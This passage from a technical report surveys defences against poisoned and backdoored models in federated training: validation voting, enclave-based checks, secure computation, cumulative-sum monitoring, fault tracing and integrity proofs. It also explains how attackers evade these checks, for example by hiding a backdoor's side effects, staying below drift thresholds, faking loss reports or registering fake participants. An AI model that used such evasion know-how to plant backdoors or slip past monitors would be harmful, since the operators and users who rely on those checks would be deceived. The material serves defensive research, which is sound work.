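The left side prevents the liars from rejecting a clean model by themselves, and the right side lets the honest voters reject a poisoned model without the liars' help. With ten voters and three liars, q can be 4, 5, 6 or 7. If q were 3, the liars could reject any model, and if it were 8, the seven honest voters could not reject one on their own. With five liars no quorum works, so the method needs an honest majority.

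Honest voters also make mistakes, especially when their data are few or unusual. Let a be the number of honest voters who reject a clean model by mistake, and m the number who miss a poisoned one. The condition becomes

n_M + a < q ≤ n − n_M − m

With three liars and one mistake of each kind, q can only be 5 or 6. With two mistakes of each kind, no value of q works, because it would have to be above 5 and no higher than 5. So a vote of ten, seven of them honest, can still fail if two of the seven are unreliable.

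The number of liars also varies from round to round, because the server draws the voters at random. If 10% of a large population is malicious, a panel of ten will include at least five liars in about 1.6 of every 1,000 rounds. If 20% is malicious, this rises to about 33. With a quorum of five, the liars could reject any model in those rounds. Larger panels make such rounds rarer.

Another way to deal with mistaken voters is to compare their evidence. In Biswas and colleagues' serverless system, a node that suspects a neighbour's model tries to reconstruct the trigger and asks that neighbour's other contacts what they found. If the backdoor is real, the nodes tend to reconstruct similar patterns. False alarms come from each node's own data, so the patterns look random and do not match. The node rejects the model only if a minimum number of others report a similar pattern. This minimum has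 to exceed the expected number of attackers, and each node needs at least one more honest neighbour than the minimum. To withstand three attackers, a node would need a minimum of four matching reports and at least five honest neighbours. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a similar system of pooled evidence and voting for language models.

### What BaFFLe caught

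Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants and on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, with 3,550. Ten voters judged each round, and none of them had examples of the backdoor. These are the false positive rates with a quorum of five and a history of 20 rounds:

| | Participants vote | Server judges alone |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.1–2.9% | 11.4–19.3% |
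| FEMNIST | 0% | 0–17.9% |

Neither arrangement missed an attack at these settings. The ranges cover three ways of dividing the data between the participants and the server. In the CIFAR-10 split that gave the server the most data, about eleven times as much as an average participant had, the server still raised false alarms in 11.4% of harmless rounds, compared with 2.1% for the vote. Combining several judgements can greatly reduce false alarms. If ten voters each raise a false alarm 15% of the time, independently, five or more will do so in only about 1% of rounds.

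The perfect detection rate may overstate how well the method works. Each setting included at most 15 poisoned rounds, and catching all 15 is compatible with a real miss rate of up to 18%. Andreina and colleagues also chose the history of 20 rounds after comparing the results for 10, 20 and 30. With a history of 30 rounds, the participants' vote missed between 20% and 60% of the attacks on CIFAR-10.

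With a history of ten rounds, BaFFLe missed every attack on FEMNIST, whoever did the judging and however the data were divided. It also raised no false alarms, so an operator who checked only for those would have thought the gate was working perfectly. Andreina and colleagues suggest that the history was too short. At that length, each voter's threshold averages only two earlier factors. Yet with the same setting, BaFFLe caught nearly all the attacks on CIFAR-10. The safest way for an operator to find out whether a setting works is to plant harmless test attacks in a copy of the system.

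Andreina and colleagues also tested their method against an attacker who knew it and its settings, and who sent a poisoned update only if it passed the test on the attacker's own data. When the participants and the server voted together, they caught all of these attacks. The participants alone missed 11% in one of the three data splits, and the server alone missed 33% in two of them. The attack is difficult because the attacker cannot see the voters' data and so cannot be sure how the model will behave on them.

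But some of these votes were close. In the worst case only about five of the ten voters recognised the poisoned model, so a single liar among those five could have let it through. Andreina and colleagues estimate that a panel of ten could include up to three liars even if half the honest voters were mistaken. That leaves almost no margin, because with three liars the quorum must be at least four, and half of the seven honest voters is three or four. The estimate also leaves out honest voters who reject clean models.

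The choice of attacks limits the results further. On CIFAR-10, Andreina and colleagues used Bagdasaryan and colleagues' cars-to-birds backdoor, with a striped background as the trigger. On FEMNIST, the attacker made the model mislabel an entire class, which any voter with examples of that class could see. Both attacks had visible side effects on ordinary examples, and BaFFLe detects only those side effects. Andreina and colleagues conjecture that other tests could replace theirs for other kinds of backdoor.

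In *CrowdGuard*, Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022) later tested BaFFLe against an attacker who trained the model both to carry the backdoor and to look normal. BaFFLe did not stop the attack, and the backdoor worked on 80% of triggered inputs. However, Rieger and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they used a less mature model whose clean history began at round 100. Andreina and colleagues had switched BaFFLe on no earlier than round 500, because error rates change too erratically before then. The result is still a warning, since an attacker would have good reason to hide the side effects.

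Sending the history also uses a lot of bandwidth. With 20 models of about 10 MB each, every voter downloads around 200 MB, although compression could cut this to about 20 MB. A history of 20 language models, each with a billion two-byte weights, would take up about 40 GB.

### The cost of discarding whole rounds

Kabir and colleagues object that because BaFFLe discards whole rounds, an attacker who poisons every round could stop the training. The arithmetic supports this objection. If 10% of participants are malicious and the server picks ten at random per round, only about 35% of rounds will have no attacker (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A perfect gate would discard the other 65%. With 100 participants per round, even 1% malicious would spoil about 63% of rounds.

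If voters test each participant's model separately, a malicious voter could try to reconstruct private data from it. *FLShield* gives voters mixtures of participants' updates instead. The server either combines each update with others that resemble it, or groups similar updates and averages each group. The voters test the mixtures, and the server keeps the updates that correspond to the better-performing half. Kabir and colleagues found that known reconstruction methods could not recover training images from these mixtures.

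They also changed what the voters report. Suppose a mixture lowers the loss on cats by 0.2 and raises the loss on dogs by 0.4. A voter whose data are 90% cats sees an overall improvement of 0.14, while one whose data are 90% dogs sees a deterioration of 0.34. Both are honest, but the server could easily mistake one for a liar. If they report each class separately, both give the same two numbers. Real reports will not match exactly, but Kabir and colleagues found that honest voters agreed more when they scored each class separately, which makes false reports easier to recognise.

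### CrowdGuard

Rieger and colleagues let voters inspect individual models, but inside secure enclaves. An enclave is an isolated area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Before sending anything, a remote machine can ask for attestation, which is hardware-backed evidence of the program that the enclave is running. CrowdGuard then proceeds in five steps:

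1. Participants train their models and send them, encrypted, to an enclave on the server.
2. This enclave forwards all the models to enclaves on the participants' machines.
3. Each participant's enclave runs the models on that participant's examples and records the output of every layer.
4. It looks for models whose layers have changed in an unusual way, removes the smaller of two groups when it finds a significant difference, and repeats this until no such difference remains.
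5. It votes on each model. The server's enclave combines the votes and averages the accepted models.

CrowdGuard examines every layer because an attacker can keep the final answers on ordinary inputs normal but has to change something inside the network to make the trigger work. In step 4, the enclave uses the participant's own model for comparison. Suppose that model's outputs at some layer differ by 0.20 from those of the current joint model, and two other models' outputs differ by 0.22 and 0.50. Dividing these by the participant's 0.20 gives ratios of 1.1 and 2.5. CrowdGuard subtracts 1 from each ratio and squares the result, giving 0.01 and 2.25, which makes large differences stand out more from small ones.

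The enclaves keep the models confidential, but they do not guarantee honest votes, because a malicious participant who cannot alter the program can still give it false data. Rieger and colleagues therefore paid particular attention to how the server combines the votes.

Their standard test has 20 participants, nine of them malicious. Under simple majority voting, 11 votes are needed to reject a model. If the nine malicious participants accept everything, all 11 honest ones must recognise a poisoned model for it to be rejected. When one honest voter missed one of the nine poisoned models, the majority vote accepted that model and rejected the other eight. With two such mistakes, it rejected only seven.

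CrowdGuard treats each participant's votes on all the models as one ballot. It first sorts the ballots into two groups by similarity and discards the smaller group, then adopts the most common remaining ballot. The first step removes the nine dishonest participants who accept every model. One or two mistakes by honest participants no longer affect the result, because most honest ballots are identical. This method caught all nine poisoned models in both cases.

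A subtler group of liars might copy the honest ballot except for its verdict on one poisoned model. Rieger and colleagues expect the second stage to deal with this. But if all nine liars pass the first stage with identical ballots, at least ten of the 11 honest ballots must also be identical to outvote them, since two honest mistakes would produce a tie.

CrowdGuard identified every poisoned model and rejected no clean one in nearly all of its experiments, which used CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. This held with up to 49 malicious participants out of 100, with pixel triggers, and with participants whose data had no classes in common. The exception was the first round of training from random weights, when it accepted every model, but the attack failed to implant the backdoor. In these tests, each attacker's own model responded to the trigger every time, which probably made it easier to recognise.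 The listed experiments do not include an attack that builds up a weak backdoor over many rounds.

Checking 20 models took an average of 29.5 seconds in an enclave, compared with 12.8 seconds on a graphics processor without one. Every participant tests every model, so the total work grows with the square of the number of participants. With 20 participants there are 400 tests, and with 100 there are 10,000. Rieger and colleagues designed the system mainly for institutions with powerful machines. They also assume that the enclaves are secure and exclude known attacks on such hardware from their analysis.

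### SLVR

*SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) replaces the enclaves with cryptography. Each participant splits its update, and a random sample of its data, into secret shares and sends them to several computing nodes. Ana's contribution of 8 could become 57, 20 and 31, which add up to 108, or 8 if counting restarts from 0 at 100. One share alone looks random. The nodes exchange messages under a protocol called secure multi-party computation, which lets them calculate with the original numbers without learning them.

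The nodes use this to test every participant's model on other participants' data. If up to m_c participants may be malicious, the nodes draw a check committee of 2m_c + 1 participants for each model. If m_c is ten, the committee has 21 members, and at least 11 are honest. The members supply the data and the nodes calculate the scores, so a malicious member can distort the result only by submitting bad examples. The nodes drop extreme scores, average the rest and combine only the updates that scored best. If they dropped the ten highest and ten lowest of 21 scores, the remaining score would lie within the range of the honest scores.

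Choi and colleagues tested SLVR against attackers who knew the method and designed their updates to get past it. On CIFAR-10, SLVR outperformed earlier methods by up to 50% under these attacks. The attackers were trying to lower the model's general accuracy, which the check score measures, so the results are not evidence about backdoors.

Private validation data also help when the participants' data change, for instance when a hospital network admits new members with different patients. SLVR can collect fresh samples during training. In one experiment, the data shifted from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers. SLVR adapted to the new data, while accuracy under earlier methods dropped sharply, by 30% in one case, or failed to improve. Choi and colleagues think this happened mainly because the earlier methods used public datasets to set the limits for acceptable updates, but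 they note that those methods were not designed for such shifts.

With 100 participants, ten of them malicious, the nodes would have to test 100 models on 21 samples each, or 2,100 tests per round. They would run every test on secret-shared numbers, which is much slower than running the models normally.

### What each method reveals, costs and assumes

| | BaFFLe | CrowdGuard | SLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
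| What is tested | The aggregated model | Each participant's model | Each participant's model |
| Who can read individual updates | Nobody, if the server uses secure aggregation | Only the programs in the enclaves | Nobody, as long as most nodes are honest |
| What participants provide | One vote per round | One vote per model | Secret shares of some of their data |
| Main cost | Sending old models to voters | Running every model in every enclave | Calculating with secret shares |
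| Where honesty is needed | Most voters, with a margin for mistakes | Most participants, and the makers of the hardware | Most computing nodes, and most members of each committee |

BaFFLe requires the fewest changes to an existing system. CrowdGuard and SLVR can exclude a single bad update and keep the rest of the round, but CrowdGuard requires special hardware and SLVR requires much more computation. In the stronger version of SLVR, which is designed to handle nodes that break the protocol, a dishonest node can stop the computation but cannot falsify the result.

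All three methods count participants, and an attacker may be able to register fake ones. Kabir and colleagues consider an attacker who uses each fake participant for a single attack and then replaces it. Expelling these participants achieves little, and one person may control a majority of accounts. A phone service with open registration has to limit fake accounts before it can rely on a vote. Hospitals that know one another are less exposed, and each can also decide for itself whether to use the finished model.

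## When should an unexplained shift in performance raise an alarm?

A validation gate accepts or rejects one model at a time. Monitoring involves comparing the scores of successive models to look for the point where something changed. Statisticians call this change detection, and factories have used it since the 1920s to notice when a machine starts making worse parts.

Distributed training needs monitoring because damage can build up gradually. *FedEDAuth* (2026) describes an experiment on recognising counterfeit chips in which five of 50 participants poisoned their data, which made up 4.46% of the total. Accuracy barely changed in any one round, but the model was measurably worse by the end, whether the server combined updates using a plain average, a trimmed mean or Krum.

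An alarm need not discard anything. Its purpose is to start an investigation, which may well find that nobody did anything wrong.

### Thresholds, control charts and cumulative sums

The simplest alarm is a fixed threshold that the team chooses in advance. For example, the alarm might go off if accuracy falls below 90% or if a model is more than 0.3 points worse than its reference.

A control chart takes its limits from the normal variation of the process. The team records a measure over a period it believes was healthy, calculates the mean and standard deviation, and investigates any later value more than three standard deviations from the mean. If accuracy averaged 92.0% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the limits are 91.4% and 92.6%. While a model is still improving, the measure has no stable mean, so it makes more sense to chart the change from one round to the next.

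Both methods use only the latest value. The cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, also uses the values before it:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the drop in performance in round t, k is an allowance the tester subtracts every round, and S starts at zero. The alarm goes off when S_t exceeds a limit h. Because S can't fall below zero, a long run of good rounds can't offset later drops. In the university lecture *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) gives the rule that k should be half the shift the tester most wants to catch.

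Suppose every round lowers accuracy by 0.2 points and the scores are exact. One gate allows a drop of up to 0.3 points from the previous model, another allows the same drop from the first model, and a cumulative sum uses k = 0.1 and h = 0.5.

| Round | Drop from previous model | Drop from first model | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 (alarm) | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
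| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 (alarm) |

After 20 rounds the model has lost 4 points, but the gate that compares it with the previous model has never raised an alarm. Comparison with the fixed reference detects the decline in round two, and the cumulative sum detects it in round six.

### Fixed and moving references

The fixed reference works much better in this example, but it goes out of date. If training lifts the model from 92% to 95%, a gate that still compares against the 92% model would let it lose 3.3 points before raising an alarm.

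The cumulative sum can also miss a decline if it is slow enough. When x_t is the drop since the previous round, S_t is the drop from some earlier model, minus k for every round since, with the earlier model chosen to make the result as large as possible. A decline slower than k per round therefore never adds up. At 0.09 points a round, the model could lose 9 points in 100 rounds while S stays at zero, but a fixed reference would catch the decline in round four. It is sensible to run both checks and to replace the fixed reference only by a deliberate decision.

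Medical regulators call this problem bio-creep in drug trials, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the one it is tested against. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated bio-creep in software that its manufacturer keeps updating. One simple policy compared each update with the currently approved version, and another compared it with the original. Bio-creep occurred regularly under policies without a guaranteed error rate. They also designed policies that test candidates against the pool of earlier approved models and limit the number of bad approvals over the whole sequence. These policies controlled bio-creep and still approved most real improvements. The simulations assumed that the patient population stayed the same, which may not hold in a long-running federation.

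Some defences still compare each new model with a reference that changes during training. *FedTrident* (2026), a defence for models that classify road conditions, discards an aggregated model if either of two signs of a label-swapping attack has worsened by more than a set amount since the previous round. An attacker who stays below that amount could make progress every round. BaFFLe's voters compare each new model with recently accepted ones, so a slow enough decline can become part of their baseline.

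Sometimes the baseline has to change. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) monitors a federated system that answers questions using retrieved documents, with a target miss rate below 10%. When a smaller language model replaced the original but the old calibration was kept, the miss rate rose to 16.4%. Calibrating the new model on fresh data kept the rate at 9.9%. A team should therefore recalibrate after deliberately changing the model. It should also record the recalibration, because a careless one can make existing damage part of the baseline.

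### What false alarms cost

On the held-out set of 10,000 examples from the earlier section, chance alone typically moved the difference between two models' scores by 0.17 points. A gate at 0.3 points would therefore reject about 4% of harmless rounds. It would also catch about 28% of the rounds that really lose 0.2 points, so the decline would not go unnoticed for long. But false alarms would be so frequent that the team might well dismiss the true ones.

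A fair comparison gives both methods the same rate of false alarms. If the measurements are independent, the cumulative sum with k = 0.1 and h = 0.5 raises a false alarm about once in 150 rounds and catches the decline after five or six rounds on average. The single-round gate would need a limit of about 0.43 points to raise false alarms as rarely, and it would then take about 11 rounds to catch the same decline.

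Engineers express both quantities as average run lengths, the average number of measurements before an alarm. These figures from JMP, a statistics software company, compare a control chart with a cumulative sum at common settings:

| Size of shift, in standard deviations | Control chart | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
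| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The control chart is quicker only for large shifts. Bourazas notes that practitioners often run the two together.

A false positive rate of 3% produces about 30 false alarms over 1,000 clean rounds, or one every 33 rounds. If each alarm discards a round, participants lose 30 rounds of work. If each sends training back ten rounds, they lose 300. If somebody spends four hours investigating each alarm, that takes 120 hours, or three working weeks.

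A second test on fresh examples cuts the 30 false alarms to about one if it also has a 3% false positive rate and its errors are independent of the first test's. The second test also reduces sensitivity. If each test catches a real drop 80% of the time, both catch it only 64% of the time. With a cumulative sum, the team can instead raise the alarm threshold h. In Bourazas's table for k = 0.5, with k and h in standard deviations, raising h from 2.8 to 5.1 lengthens the average time between false alarms from 100 measurements to 1,000.

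Such tables assume that successive measurements are independent, but each model in federated training starts from the last one, so an unlucky score can persist for several rounds. In Bourazas's example, a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring measurements cuts the average run between false alarms from 200 measurements to 38. The standard remedy is to predict each value from the ones before it and monitor the prediction errors. Alternatively, a team can run its monitor on a long stretch of clean training and count the alarms.

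### Averages and individual participants

An average over participants can hide serious damage to one of them, just as overall accuracy can hide damage to one group of examples. When many participants adapt a large language model to their own data, each round starts from the previous aggregated model. Oh and Bui (2026) argue in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* that small declines in safety or factual reliability could therefore accumulate even while task accuracy stays high. They reviewed 12 benchmarks and found none that tested model behaviour under federated learning's privacy constraints. They did not measure how often such declines accumulate in practice.

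Monitoring every participant separately raises more false alarms than monitoring their average. With 100 participants and a 3% false-alarm rate for each, 95% of clean rounds would raise at least one. The choice also affects which devices are retrained. *DriftGuard* (2026), which deals with data that change at different times on different devices, includes both approaches among its baselines. One retrains every device when the average accuracy falls too low, and the other retrains only the devices whose own accuracy has fallen below the threshold.

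*Adversarial Client Detection via Non-parametric Subspace Monitoring* (2023) runs a cumulative sum on each participant's updates. The server learns what updates look like from the early rounds, then converts later ones into ranks. The ranks of honest updates follow a known pattern, so the operator can simulate them before training and choose an alarm threshold that gives the desired time between false alarms. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) applies a cumulative sum to models deployed in mobile networks, where no labelled examples are available. It tracks an estimate of the error and proves a lower bound on the average time between false alarms. This bound grows exponentially with the alarm threshold, h.

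Other monitors rely on what participants report. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol B and Binu V P, 2026) describes a server that flags participants whose training loss jumps between rounds, or hardly moves while it is still high, and gives them less weight for the next few rounds. The change is measured relative to the previous loss, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.80 is a 60% change. In a test on handwritten digits, with five participants over 20 rounds, final accuracy was 84% with this defence and 41% without it.

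The test was very small, and its thresholds were fixed in advance. The result is also hard to interpret. The attack consisted of false loss reports, which plain federated averaging does not use, so the reports alone cannot explain the 41%. An attacker could also evade this monitor by reporting a smoothly falling loss while sending a poisoned update.

### When is a shift unexplained?

A shift is unexplained if it is larger than the usual noise and nothing the team knows about accounts for its timing, size and location. A planned change to the training settings might explain a half-point drop at every hospital, but not an eight-point drop at just one. Unexpected improvements are worth checking too, because test examples may have leaked into the training data.

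The team can judge whether an unexplained shift in performance should raise an alarm only if it has kept records. Gorkhali and Shrestha (2026), in *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare*, recommend recording the model version, the participating institutions, the software version, the training and privacy settings, the aggregation method, each site's test results and the approval status for every round. They also recommend recording the version of each hospital's data format, because one hospital that converts a field differently can feed inconsistent updates into the shared model.

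Most of the causes on an investigator's list are harmless:

- **A changed mix of participants.** If a model scores 95% on one group and 85% on another, equal numbers from each give an average of 90%. If the second group grows to 70% of the total, the average falls to 88%, although the model is no worse for anybody.
- **Data drift.** The world changes, and the participants' data change with it. *Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices* (2026) gives the example of a simulated heatwave that altered temperature and voltage readings from vehicles. Its checks against attackers could delay contributions from an honest vendor in such conditions.
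- **Software faults.** A hospital may update the program that prepares its scans, or a data field may go missing.
- **A changed evaluation.** Somebody may have corrected labels in the test set or installed a new version of the scoring program.

Treating every shift as an attack is risky. *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* (2026) proposes removing a participant from any round in which its weights drift from their expected distribution, to protect against poisoning. But a clinic's weights could drift in the same way because it has new patients.

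If data drift caused the shift, the remedy is often more training. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Free Federated Continual Forecasting via Two-Tier Replay* (2026), a confirmed drift alarm from a single participant starts a new training round for all participants, including those whose data have not changed, because averaging only the affected ones could pull the model too far towards the new conditions.

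### Tracing the cause

It makes sense to begin with the steps that cost least and reveal least about individual participants.

1. **Rerun the evaluation.** The investigator tests both the new model and the stored reference model again. If the reference model has also lost points, the evaluation has changed. If the drop disappears, it was probably noise, although several repeats may be needed to rule out an intermittent fault.
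2. **Compare groups.** A drop that appears everywhere suggests a fault in the shared software or the training settings, while a drop in one group suggests something about that group's data. Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets*, mention country, class and time of day as useful divisions.
3. **Replay from a checkpoint.** The investigator finds the last good model and repeats the training from there. A cumulative sum helps, because the decline probably began just after S was last at zero. Testing the midpoint and halving the range each time locates a sudden drop among 64 saved models in six tests.
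4. **Leave out some participants.** If the drop disappears without a particular participant's updates, that participant contributed to it. This does not prove malice, since careless labelling can have the same effect.

Gill, Anwar and Gulzar (2023) built *FedDebug*, a tool for the last two steps. It stores every participant's model during training, so a developer can return to the round where performance began to fall, say round 8, and see who contributed to it. To find the faulty participant without any test data, FedDebug feeds randomly generated images to all the models and compares which of their neurons respond. The developer then removes that participant and retrains from round 8. In simulated tests, FedDebug identified a single faulty participant every time, and several at once with 90.3% accuracy. Storing the records added 1.2% to the time a training round took.

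Secure aggregation rules out FedDebug, which needs the individual models. The server can still rerun the evaluation. It can also compare groups if they come from its own test set or if participants agree to report combined scores for each group. It can save every aggregated model and find the round where the problem started, but it cannot recompute that round from the individual models. It has to ask participants to train again, and by then some phones will be offline and others will hold different data.

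Secure aggregation blocks the last step most directly, since the server cannot subtract an update it has no access to. Running the protocol again without the suspect would defeat the protocol's purpose. In the earlier example, Ana, Ben and Chloe's contributions added up to 12. If Ben and Chloe send the same values again without Ana, the server gets 4 and can calculate that Ana's contribution was 8.

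*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman et al., 2023) offers a compromise based on group testing, which finds a few infected people by testing pooled samples. Suppose five hospitals, A to E, form two overlapping groups: A, B and D in one, and B, C and E in the other. The server sees only each group's combined model. If the first group's model fails a test and the second group's passes, B, C and E are cleared, leaving A and D as suspects. More groups would narrow the list further.

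This approach reduces privacy, because in this example a secure sum over only three participants, instead of five, protects each hospital. Xhemrishi and colleagues found that their method made few errors in identifying attackers who had poisoned their data in networks of moderate size, such as 15 participants. If every group contains an attacker, every group fails its test and the method flags everyone.

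Augenstein and colleagues showed how to diagnose some software faults without looking at any participant individually. They simulated a keyboard model with a fault that joined the first two words of some sentences, which the program then failed to recognise. A developer would notice a sudden rise in unknown words but could not read the messages to find out why. The researchers therefore trained a second model, on the participants' devices and with differential privacy, to generate typical unknown words. Without the fault, these were technical terms such as "regex" and "xcode". With the fault in 10% of sentences, seven of the ten most likely "words" were pairs such as "i have" and "you can", which points to the cause. The method needs only combined updates, but differential privacy makes it suited to widespread faults and poor at finding a lone attacker.

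### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, documents a decline in performance that routine tests missed. The faults were in Anthropic's own systems for running its finished Claude models, and involved neither poisoning nor distributed training by strangers.

The first fault began on August 5, when 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to those servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Two more faults began on August 25 and 26. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other came from a compiler, a program that translates code for the hardware, and sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word.

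A rough calculation shows why the first fault could escape notice. If misdirected requests scored 25 points lower on a quality test, the average would fall by 0.2 points when 0.8% of requests were misdirected and by 4 points when 16% were. The effect on individual users could be much worse than the average, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong server.

Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. The evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Rerunning a prompt did not reliably reproduce the faults either. With the compiler fault, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the behaviour depended on whether debugging tools were on. An earlier workaround had hidden this fault since December,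 and engineers exposed it when they removed the workaround.

Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's load change, which looked routine. Privacy rules also restricted their access to users' conversations, so they could not simply read the bad answers. Developers of federated models face a stricter version of this restriction.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions of its systems, and said it would continuously test the quality of the systems that serve users. It also asked users to keep reporting problems, because their descriptions of specific changes had helped isolate the faults.

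## What do integrity checks on updates and weights prove?

Integrity checks examine updates, model files and the machines that produced them, rather than the model's answers. "Integrity" can mean that somebody computed the model as specified, by running the agreed program and leaving the result unaltered, or that the model is benign. People often confuse these two claims, but the first does not imply the second. If the model learns from some participants' data that striped cars are birds, it will have a backdoor even if the agreed program ran correctly and nobody altered the result.

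Cryptography and special hardware can provide strong evidence of correct computation. Evidence that a model is benign is statistical and much weaker.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, called a hash, such as a string of 64 letters and digits. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A tester can record the hash of the release candidate that passed the tests, and whoever installs the model can compare it with the hash of their own copy to confirm that they have the same file.

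An attacker who swaps the model might also swap the published hash, so the developer signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key approved this exact file. If the model already contained a backdoor when the developer signed it, the signature will still be valid.

Signatures also stay valid on old files, so an operator could restore an outdated checkpoint undetected unless the system keeps a protected record of which checkpoint is current. Daly and colleagues describe such a record in Google's September 2026 system. Suppose a program saves a signed and encrypted checkpoint after each training round and publishes a model every ten rounds. If the machine fails during round 206, training can resume from the checkpoints of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one. This protects privacy,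 because repeating round 200 would publish its model again with different random noise, and comparing the two versions could reveal more about the data.

### Proving that a hidden update follows a rule

Secure aggregation prevents the server from inspecting a participant's update. Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *EIFFeL*, designed a protocol in which participants prove that their hidden updates satisfy a public rule. A typical rule limits the update's size:

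Valid(u) = 1 if ‖u‖₂ < ρ, and 0 otherwise

Here u is the update and ρ is the limit, which the server calculates from a small public dataset. The update's norm, ‖u‖₂, is the square root of the sum of its squared values. An update of (3, 4) has a norm of 5 and passes a limit of 6. If an attacker multiplies it by ten, the norm is 50 and the update fails.

The participants check one another's proofs in each round:

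1. Each participant splits its update into secret shares, along with a proof that the update obeys the rule, and distributes them to the others.
2. The others check their shares and publish short summaries of the proof.
3. The server combines the summaries and excludes anyone whose proof fails.
4. The remaining participants add up the shares they hold, and the server recovers the total from these sums.

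The shares are points on a curve. If at most one participant is dishonest, a straight line is enough. To hide her contribution of 8, Ana picks a random line that starts at 8, such as 8 + 5x, and hands out its values at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 13, 18, 23 and 28. One point is consistent with any starting value, but two points determine the line and reveal the 8. If somebody reports 30 instead of 23, the other three points still lie on one line, so the server can ignore the false one.

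Lines can also be added. Suppose Ben hides his 3 with 3 + 2x and Chloe hides her 1 with 1 + 9x. The three shares at x = 1 add up to 28, and those at x = 2 add up to 44. The line through these two sums equals 12 at x = 0, which is the correct total. The real protocol uses modular arithmetic and curves that need more points.

The proof also uses polynomials. Checking the norm requires many multiplications because every value must be squared. The participant encodes the inputs of these multiplications in two polynomials, f and g, and the results in a third, h. If every multiplication is correct, f · g = h. The others test this equation at a random point. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a false proof is unlikely to pass. In Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' tests, the chance was about one in a trillion.

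EIFFeL's guarantee holds if fewer than about a third of the participants are malicious. It removes bad updates and keeps the rest. In RoFL, an earlier design, the server had to abort the whole round if even one update was malformed.

A valid proof shows only that the update obeys the rule. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues state that the final sum includes every honest update and may also include malicious updates that obey the rule. If the rule limits an update's norm to 6, a poisoned update with a norm of 5.9 is accepted. Their definition of an honest participant assumes that its update passes. An update of norm 7 from a clinic with unusual patients would be excluded, just as an attacker's would. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also assume that the server wants bad updates removed. *EIFL* (2026), a separate project despite its name, aims to protect the model's integrity against an untrusted server.

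A round with updates of 1,000 values took 2.4 seconds with 100 participants, ten of them malicious, and 10.4 seconds with 250 participants. Even small networks have far more than 1,000 weights, so Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compressed the updates. They reduced each update for a 273,000-weight image model to 10,000 values, which lowered accuracy by about 7%. Each participant still had to transfer 132 MB per round. Traffic grows in proportion to the number of values, so an uncompressed update of a million weights would need about 13 GB.

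### Attestation and Google's 2026 system

Attestation, which CrowdGuard also uses, relies on signed hashes. When an enclave starts, the processor hashes the software it loads and signs the hashes with a key tied to the chip. A remote machine checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the expected program.

In Google's system, this evidence determines who can decrypt the participants' data:

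1. Developers write the training program and publish an access policy in a public log. The policy contains the program itself and hashes of the software that will run it.
2. A phone checks that the log lists both the policy and the software of the key service, which also runs in secure hardware.
3. The phone encrypts its training data, binds them cryptographically to the policy, and uploads them.
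4. The key service gives decryption keys only to machines whose attestation matches the policy.
5. One main machine runs the program and shares the work among others, after checking their attestation.
6. The program adds noise for differential privacy and releases the resulting model. The operators never have access to the raw data.

Outside experts can read the program, rebuild the server software from its public source code and check that the hashes match. If somebody changed one line of the program, it would no longer match the policy, and the key service would not let it decrypt the uploads. The keys also expire, for example after 30 days.

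This is strong evidence that the published program trained the model, but the log doesn't contain everything that went into the model. Operators can supply parameters and other information while the program runs without publishing them. Auditors can see how the program uses these inputs, but not what they are. If a program loaded its starting weights this way, the log would not show whether those weights were clean.

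Google has used the system to train models with up to 10 million weights for its Gboard keyboard. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need graphics processors in the secure machines.

### What a malicious phone can still do

Google designed the system mainly for privacy. The following conclusions about poisoning are an inference from the design, not something Google has measured.

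In Google's older system, each phone computed gradients and sent them to the server, so anyone who controlled a phone could send any numbers. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used the same ability to replace a joint model. In the new system, the phone sends training examples and the published program computes the gradients, so a malicious phone can no longer multiply its update by 100 or send one that no real data would produce.

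An attacker can still send false data, because attestation covers the server's software and cannot show that a person really typed a sentence. For example, an attacker could upload sentences in which a rare phrase is always followed by a chosen word, and the program would train on them exactly as specified. Training on a server with attested software therefore rules out direct manipulation of updates but leaves data poisoning possible.

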